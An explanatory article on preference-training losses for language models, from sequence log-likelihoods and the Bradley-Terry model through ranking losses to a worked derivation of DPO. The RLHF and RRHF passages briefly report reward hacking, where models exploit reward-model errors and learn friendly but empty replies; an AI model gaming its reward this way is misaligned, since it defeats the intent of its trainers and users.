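# Preference losses built on sequence log-likelihood ratios, from whole answers to single reasoning steps

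## How a language model scores a text, and what a preference pair records

A preference loss is a formula for training a language model on comparisons. In each comparison, a judge, usually a person and sometimes another model, marks one of two outputs for the same request as better. The loss turns that judgement into a number, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. One family of these losses compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two outputs, usually relative to those of an earlier copy of the model, and passes the difference through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known member of the family, DPO, and later researchers applied the same comparison to single steps of a chain of reasoning.

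### From the next token to a whole text

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

The same next-token probabilities give a probability for any finished text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, start from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

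$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before it. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions goes by the name of policy.)

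Suppose the prompt is "Name a flower and its colour", the output is "Roses are red", and each word is one token. The model gives "Roses" a probability of 0.5, "are" a probability of 0.8 after "Roses", and "red" a probability of 0.9 after "Roses are". The probability of the whole output is the product of these, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

In practice everyone works with logarithms, because products of hundreds of numbers below one become too small for a computer to store, while sums of their logarithms stay manageable. The sequence log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens:

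$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms the three tokens contribute about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which sum to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

No probability exceeds one, so every term in this sum is zero or negative, and each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. A fourth token with probability 0.9 would take the example from −1.02 to −1.13. In longer texts, this effect can outweigh the model's confidence in each token. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have a total log-likelihood of about −6.9, while a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each have a lower total, about −10.5, although the model predicts each of them much more confidently. Raw log-likelihood is therefore a poor way to rank texts of different lengths, and this problem is behind some of the later disputes over preference losses.

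Scoring a text is also much faster than writing one. A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can compute the next-token distributions for every position of an existing text in a single pass, which gives all the terms of the sum, but it has to generate new text one token at a time. A loss that needs only log-likelihoods can therefore be computed on a fixed set of texts, with no generation during training.

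### Learning from good examples

A high log-likelihood means that a text is typical of what the model would write, not that it is true or useful. The usual first step towards useful outputs is supervised fine-tuning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, define this as further training of a language model to maximise the log-likelihood of a sequence of target tokens, given a sequence of input tokens. Xiao and Zhu illustrate it with a prompt that asks for the square of 2 and the target output "The result is 4." The loss covers only the words of the answer, so training does not push the model to produce the prompt, which serves as context.

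Supervised fine-tuning requires people to supply good outputs, and its data includes no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Absolute grades are difficult too, because it is hard to write a marking standard that all annotators will agree on and apply in the same way. Asking which of two answers is better avoids both difficulties.

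The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a dispreferred output $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the standard recipe, developers sample both outputs from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, then ask labellers to choose between them. The pair records only which output the labeller preferred, not by how much or why. The preferred output may still be bad, since a valid pair can consist of two bad answers.

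### Turning a choice into a number

To train on such records one needs a model of how the choices come about. The common one assumes that every output has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that labellers tend to choose the output with the higher reward, more reliably so as the gap widens. The sigmoid function converts the gap into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

It gives 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive $z$ and approaches 0 for large negative $z$. Applied to a difference of rewards, it yields the Bradley-Terry model:

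$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$ turns the first form into the second. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. For most of its history, the model had little to do with language. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications of paired comparisons.

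Fitting the model to data means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, that amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Some values:

| Reward of preferred minus reward of dispreferred output | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

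The loss is steep when the rewards rank a pair in the wrong order and almost flat when they rank it correctly by a wide margin, so most of the gradient comes from pairs that the current rewards rank wrongly.

Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula. If two outputs have rewards 3 and 1, the probability of preferring the first is σ(2), or 0.88. Add 10 to both and the rewards become 13 and 11, but the difference is still 2 and the probability still 0.88. In general

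$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and Rafailov and colleagues state the fact in a slightly stronger form: the constant $c$ may be different for every prompt. Comparisons made within prompts therefore cannot reveal whether a reward of 3 is high or low, or whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another. Developers who want a definite scale have to impose one, for instance by shifting the rewards so that they average zero. For DPO this looseness turns out to be an advantage, because the one term in its derivation that is too expensive to compute depends only on the prompt. Multiplying the rewards is another matter. Doubling 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

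The Bradley-Terry model makes the fairly strong assumption that labellers' preferences place all outputs for a prompt on a single reward scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each a reward gap of 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of rewards can fit labellers who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they weigh accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

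### The older route through a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the established way to use preference pairs before DPO, and it has three stages. Developers first apply supervised fine-tuning. They then train a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the collected pairs. In the last stage the language model writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version, with a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. Without such a penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, training may exploit the reward model's errors.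 Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, where the model might otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The full objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and over outputs that the model itself generates. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the constant β sets how strongly the penalty pulls towards it.

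KL in this formula stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as an average log-ratio. One draws outputs from the trained model, takes for each the log-probability under the trained model minus the log-probability under the reference model, and averages:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

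KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5 each and the trained model gives 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51. The order of the arguments matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

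The quantity inside the average, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is the log-ratio of a single text. If training raises the probability of "Roses are red" from 0.36 to 0.72, its log-ratio is log 2, about 0.69. A text that becomes less likely has a negative log-ratio. Both log-likelihoods are sums over tokens, so the log-ratio is as well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, RLHF implementations often estimate the penalty at each token as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token, and usually add the reward model's score only at the end of the output. RLHF uses the log-ratio only as a penalty, whereas DPO uses it in place of the reward.

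### Feedback on the answer and feedback on the steps

For an essay or a chat reply, one judgement on the whole text may be all that anyone can give. A worked solution has parts that can be right or wrong separately. Take this problem: four boxes hold six pencils each, a teacher adds eight more pencils, shares all of them equally among four pupils, and then each pupil loses one. How many does each pupil have left? A model writes:

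1. 4 × 6 = 24 pencils in the boxes.
2. 24 + 8 = 32 pencils in total.
3. 32 ÷ 4 = 6 pencils for each pupil.
4. 6 − 1 = 5, so each pupil has 5 left.

The third step is wrong, since 32 ÷ 4 is 8 and the right answer is 7. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, here that 5 is incorrect, so it penalises the two correct steps along with the wrong one. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, approving the first two and marking the third as the error. Xiao and Zhu connect this difference to the credit assignment problem, a long-standing problem in machine learning of working out which of many actions caused a failure.

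The fourth step is awkward to label because it subtracts correctly from a wrong number. Uesato and colleagues had annotators point to the first major mistake, then labelled every step before it correct and the rest incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave no labels after the first incorrect step, which kept the annotators' work comparable to judging the whole solution. Both groups used the labels to train process reward models, which score each step. Their outcome-supervised models were trained only on whether the final answer was right.

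Outcome supervision has a second weakness, which appears if the model slips again and writes "6 + 1 = 7" as its last step. The two errors cancel, so the answer is correct and the solution passes a check of the final answer. Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers came with faulty reasoning on grade-school word problems. A model they trained on final-answer correctness got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to the 22.3% of a model they fine-tuned on human-written solutions. Among solutions with a correct answer, however, 19.8% of the first model's contained a reasoning error, against 11.4% of the second's. The direction of this gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the raters disagreed considerably about what counted as an error. Depending on whether one rater or both had to object, the first figure could range from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%.

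Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision, using a stronger base model, about 800,000 human step labels and harder competition problems. They had reward models choose among many sampled solutions to each problem. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a held-out test set, well ahead of the outcome-supervised model. The two models had learned from different data, so they repeated the comparison at a smaller scale, keeping the solutions identical and varying only the type of feedback. Process supervision did better again, although the labels in that experiment came from their large reward model instead of from people.

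## 2019 to early 2023: contrasting good and bad outputs by likelihood

The simplest way to use a preference pair is to fine-tune the model on the preferred output and discard the other, but this can make the discarded output more likely too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses in a dataset of human-judged dialogues. The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses rose together, and some dispreferred responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

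Raising a target token's probability lowers the total probability of all other tokens at that position, but the supervised loss does not single out the tokens of a bad answer. Good and bad answers to the same question also tend to share a topic, a format and much of their wording. For example, the preferred answer to "Is a whale a fish?" might be "No, a whale is a mammal" and the dispreferred one "Yes, a whale is a fish". Training on the first makes "a whale is a" more likely after "No", and probably after "Yes" as well.

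In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already reported a related problem in summarisation. They generated candidate summaries of news articles with BART, a model trained to reproduce one human-written reference summary per article, and ranked the candidates by ROUGE, a measure of word and phrase overlap with the reference. Between a better candidate and a worse one, BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.80% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

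### Lowering the probability of unwanted tokens

An early remedy addressed a cruder failure, language models' tendency to repeat themselves. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next word. One continuation ended with the word "Portuguese" repeated over and over. Across the model's continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

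Their method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the supervised loss at each position:

$$L_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of the correct token $y_t$. The second, weighted by α, lowers the probability of every token in $C_t$, a set of unwanted candidates. In the paper, $C_t$ contains all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. A program can find these tokens, so no human labelling is needed.

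Before multiplying by α, the penalty for an unwanted token is 2.30 when its probability is 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and only 0.01 at 0.01, so it fades as the token becomes rare. If training minimised the token's log-probability directly, the loss would fall without limit as the probability approached zero. Unbounded objectives like this are risky, and Rafailov and colleagues later found that a version of DPO without its weighting of examples could make a model degenerate.

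The penalty above applies only to text from the training set, but repetition builds up in text the model writes. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the model generates continuations and the penalty applies to each token in a repeated phrase. Half the updates in this stage used the original token-level loss, to preserve the model's general ability. The first stage cut repeats from 44.2% to 28.3%, and 1,500 updates of the second cut them to 5.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's continuations to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

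Unlikelihood training works when someone can identify the bad tokens. That is easy for repetition but much harder for a preference pair, where a labeller has only judged one whole answer worse than the other. Most of the words in the worse answer may be fine.

### Ranking whole outputs

The next group of methods avoids this difficulty by comparing the likelihoods of complete outputs. All of them start from a score for each text:

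$$s_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{a}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $a = 0$ the score is the ordinary sequence log-likelihood, and with $a = 1$ it is the average log-probability per token. The methods then apply a hinge loss to the gap between two scores:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - [s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

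While the gap is below the constant δ, training widens it. Once the gap reaches δ, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the model. The table shows one pair during training, with $a = 0$ and $δ = 1$. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry loss for the same gap, for comparison.

| Log-likelihood of preferred output | Log-likelihood of dispreferred output | Gap | Hinge loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
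|---|---|---|---|---|
| −42.0 | −41.6 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| −41.5 | −42.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −41.2 | −42.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −40.0 | −43.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.05 |

A gap of 1 means the preferred output is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. For larger gaps, the hinge loss is flat, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling.

The hinge loss depends only on the gap between the two log-likelihoods, so it is also zero if they are −52 and −53, even though both outputs would then be far less likely than at the start. The methods therefore usually add a supervised term, which keeps some good text likely in absolute terms.

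BRIO ranks a whole list of candidate summaries, $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, from best to worst by ROUGE. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{BRIO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) + \gamma \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; (j-i)\,\delta - s_\theta(y_i) + s_\theta(y_j)\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the reference summary. The threshold grows with the distance between two candidates in the ranking, so the best and the worst have to be furthest apart. The exponent $a$ is a tuned setting. Liu and colleagues got their best results with the ranking term weighted at γ = 100, but they could not drop the supervised term. A model fine-tuned on the ranking term alone could still score summaries but could no longer write them.

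After this training, the better candidate had the higher probability 79.63% of the time, up from 54.80%. Beam search looks for a high-probability output by keeping several partial texts, or beams, at once. Going from 4 beams to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 42.79, because a more thorough search for likely summaries found worse ones. The same change raised BRIO's score from 47.78 to 48.23. BART had also learned to write "click here" from a few of its reference summaries. The phrase appeared in 96 of BART's test summaries and none of BRIO's.

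Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, introduced, uses plain log-likelihoods and a constant threshold:

$$L_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

In SLiC, the two outputs are the model's own candidates, and the one more similar to the reference counts as preferred. SLiC measures similarity in the model's internal representations instead of by word overlap. The supervised term can be replaced with a KL penalty that compares the model with its fine-tuned starting point at each token of the reference. The two options performed about equally well, and about 85% of the improvement remained without either. These experiments scored summaries by ROUGE, which may miss some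 kinds of damage to a model.

BRIO and the original SLiC had no human preferences in them, since their rankings came from similarity to a reference. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the SLiC loss and replaced the similarity measure with human judgements. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, made a similar move with a different loss. Each prompt has several responses, which may come from the model itself, from other models or from people, and a reward model or human labellers rank them. The loss is

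$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i > r_j} \max\big(0,\; s_\theta(y_j) - s_\theta(y_i)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$, and $y_{\text{best}}$ has the highest reward. RRHF averages over length ($a = 1$) and sets the threshold to zero, so a pair stops mattering as soon as its scores are in the right order.

Summing token log-likelihoods instead of averaging them can determine whether a pair incurs any ranking loss. For example, if a preferred output of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of −80 and a dispreferred output of 10 tokens has one of −9, the averages are −0.8 and −0.9. These are already in the right order, so RRHF's ranking term is zero. SLiC uses the sums, which differ by −71, so with δ = 1 its loss is 72, mostly because of the difference in length.

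Yuan and colleagues used RRHF to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on dialogues, and compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Human judges preferred RRHF's response in 27 comparisons and PPO's in 25, with 48 ties. RRHF needed one or two models during training, compared with four for PPO. Alpaca's average reward rose from −1.18 before this training to −1.03 with RRHF, but only to −1.14 when the ranking term was removed, so most of the gain came from the contrast between responses.

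RRHF normally has no KL penalty, on the grounds that it samples its responses before training starts. One experiment suggests that this timing matters. When Yuan and colleagues sampled fresh responses from the model during training, the average reward rose to 0.34, but the model had learned to write friendly, empty replies that the reward model scored highly. Perplexity rose to 63.78, from about 14 in the ordinary version. Adding a KL penalty lowered perplexity to 19.76 and the reward to −0.86, but it required the extra reference model that RRHF was meant to avoid.

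The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Source of the judgement | Averages over length? | Supervised term | What holds the model near its starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | A rule that finds repeats | No, it works token by token | On the training text | The supervised term |
| BRIO | ROUGE | Partly, through the exponent | On the reference | The supervised term |
| SLiC | Similarity to the reference | No | On the reference, unless a KL penalty replaces it | The supervised term or the KL penalty |
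| SLiC-HF | Human preferences, directly or through a trained model | No | On the reference or the best candidate | The supervised term |
| RRHF | A reward model or human labels | Yes | On the best response | The supervised term and responses fixed in advance |

### The SLiC-HF summarisation experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summarizing Reddit posts with T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters. They had about 117,000 posts with reference summaries for supervised fine-tuning, and 64,000 human preferences between other models' summaries from an earlier RLHF project.

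The direct design applies the loss to the human preference pairs unchanged. The sample-rank design first trains an 11-billion-parameter model on the preferences to predict which of two summaries people would choose. The fine-tuned T5-Large then writes eight summaries for each post, and the ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament, whose seven matches give seven preference pairs. Both designs used a threshold of 1.

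The ranking model also served as the automatic judge, comparing each system's summaries with the references:

| Training | Win rate against references | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.96% | 23.57 |
| Further fine-tuning on human-preferred summaries | 51.65% | 31.22 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.43% | 28.26 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.92% | 41.03 |
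| SLiC-HF, sample-rank | 86.21% | 37.96 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fifth rows. Both methods use eight samples per post and the same ranking model, but only SLiC-HF learns from the losing summaries, and its win rate is about 21 percentage points higher. The comparison is weaker because the model used as the judge also chose the training pairs in the sample-rank design. However, human raters agreed with the judge. On 100 posts, they chose the sample-rank summary as the best of four 73% of the time, against 13% for the reference and 5% for each of the two fine-tuned models.

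The summaries also grew much longer, and people may simply prefer more detail. Zhao and colleagues checked this by comparing summaries of similar relative length, and SLiC-HF still did better than the fine-tuned models. More worryingly, the direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training, even while the loss fell. The reported figures come from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the summaries kept lengthening because the model was trained on summaries written by other models, which may differ a lot from what T5-Large would write.

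Human raters preferred SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in the earlier project, 66% to 34%. When SLiC-HF used a reward model instead of the ranking model, they preferred it 56% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were again slightly longer, and at equal length the two methods performed about equally well. Matching PPO was still a good result for a method that needed a quarter as much memory for model weights during training, though the 11-billion-parameter ranking model is a large part of the system.

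### No stated objective, and no principled gap

RLHF has an explicit objective, so researchers can ask which model would be best under it and whether training is approaching that model. The ranking losses came with no comparable account of their optimum. Each combines a ranking term with a supervised term or a penalty, and researchers chose the weights by trial and error. BRIO worked best with a weight of 100 on the ranking term, while Yuan and colleagues found that weights of 10 and 100 made RRHF worse.

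Researchers also chose the size of the gap by trial and error. BRIO sets it by rank, while RRHF sets it to zero because results were good without a threshold and tuning one takes time. In the 2022 SLiC paper, Zhao and colleagues also tested a threshold proportional to the difference in quality between two outputs, and it did slightly worse than a constant one. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, later put these losses and DPO in a common notation. Unlike DPO's loss, the ranking terms of SLiC and RRHF contain only the current model's probabilities, so a pair whose gap is wide enough before training adds no ranking loss, even if the model has learned nothing from it.

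A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one output to the other. Suppose many labellers judge the same pair. With δ = 1, the average hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1, whether 51% or 99% of them choose the first output. The average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.04 when 51% choose it and about 4.6 when 99% do.

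## May 2023: the DPO loss, derived and worked through

Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, which trades reward against KL divergence from a reference model. The ranking losses had lacked an explicit objective of this kind. They derived the one model that maximises the objective for each reward function. The same equation can be solved for the reward, which gives the reward function for which a given model is best. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the language model's own probabilities take the place of the reward. One round of training on preference pairs then replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

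### The best model for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and some reward function $r$. KL divergence is an average log-ratio over the model's own outputs, so the two parts of the RLHF objective fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the difference between the two logarithms is the logarithm of a fraction:

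$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

The reward term $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, so it can move into the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression under the fraction line. The obstacle is that the lower expression is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible outputs do not generally add up to 1. They add up to

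$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is known as the partition function. Dividing the lower expression by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ compensates for the change:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

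$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on $\pi$, so changing $\pi$ changes only the KL term. That term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model. Researchers in reinforcement learning had derived this formula years before DPO.

The best model multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs:

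| Output | Reward | Reference probability | Best probability, β = 5 | Best probability, β = 1 | Best probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.360 | 0.182 |
| B | 2 | 0.300 | 0.356 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| C | 0 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.053 | 0.010 |

With β = 5 the best model stays close to the reference, and with β = 0.5 it writes B about four times in five. At β = 1 the objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, is 1.10 for the reference model and 1.33 for the best model. A model that always wrote B would get the highest average reward, 2, but its KL penalty would be 1.20, so its objective would be 0.80.

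Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens alone. Even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, so the formula for $\pi^*$ had been hard to use directly.

### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

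$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with β = 1, $\log Z$ is 1.33. Output A's probability falls from 0.500 to 0.360, a log-ratio of −0.33, and adding $\log Z$ recovers its reward of 1. Output B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.587, a log-ratio of 0.67, and adding $\log Z$ recovers its reward of 2.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards:

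$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\right] - \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)\right]$$

Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms are identical and cancel. The probability that labellers prefer $y_w$ becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

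For B against A this is σ(0.67 + 0.33) = σ(1), or 0.73, the same probability we get directly from the rewards of 2 and 1. If the two outputs answered different prompts, $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ would remain, and we would have to estimate it. The cancellation also works when people rank several answers to one prompt, although Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that practitioners use that version far less.

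One step remains. The formula describes the best model, which nobody has yet. DPO puts the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

where

$$m = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

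The average is now over a fixed dataset of preference pairs, whereas in RLHF it was over outputs the model generated during training. The $m$ inside the sigmoid is the margin. Each of its two terms, β times a log-ratio, is an implicit reward, which is a score the trained model gives a text without a separate reward model.

Computing the loss for a pair takes four sequence log-likelihoods, two from each model. If both outputs begin with the same tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-likelihoods once, before training. According to Lambert, this reduces peak memory by 50%.

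### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Rafailov and colleagues prove that using a log-ratio as the reward does not limit the preferences DPO can represent. This holds even though the log-ratio is more constrained than the output of a separate reward model, which can be any number. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot raise the implicit reward of every output at once.

They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same Bradley-Terry choices. They also have the same best model, since adding $f(x)$ multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. Theorem 1 assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every output a probability above zero. Under those conditions, every class of equivalent reward functions includes one of the form

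$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

for some model π.

The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from an arbitrary reward function. This term depends only on the prompt, so the resulting reward function is equivalent to the original. By the formula for the reward, it equals β times the log-ratio of the best model. In the three-output example, rewards of 1, 2 and 0 become −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. Rewards of 11, 12 and 10 lead to the same three numbers, because $\log Z$ rises by 10 as well.

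Each class includes only one such function. If models π and π′ both represented rewards from the same class, then π′ would equal π times $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero.

The condition on the reference model is mild, because the output layer of a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability. The phrase "for some model π" makes a bigger assumption, because it allows any probability distribution over texts, while a network with a fixed number of parameters can express only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens when the network cannot express the true reward. DPO then settles on the implicit reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by how often it appears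 in the data. The result can therefore depend on which pairs people happened to judge.

In the example, outputs A, B and C have rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model being trained has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can make A more likely only by making B, the best output, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, labellers mostly choose A, and training makes A more likely and B less likely. With no other comparisons and β = 10, the probabilities end at 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. This happens even with unlimited labels that are perfectly consistent with the true rewards. RLHF with the correct reward could not have lowered the average. Real models have billions of parameters,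 which makes such a tight constraint unlikely, but there are still vastly more possible texts than parameters.

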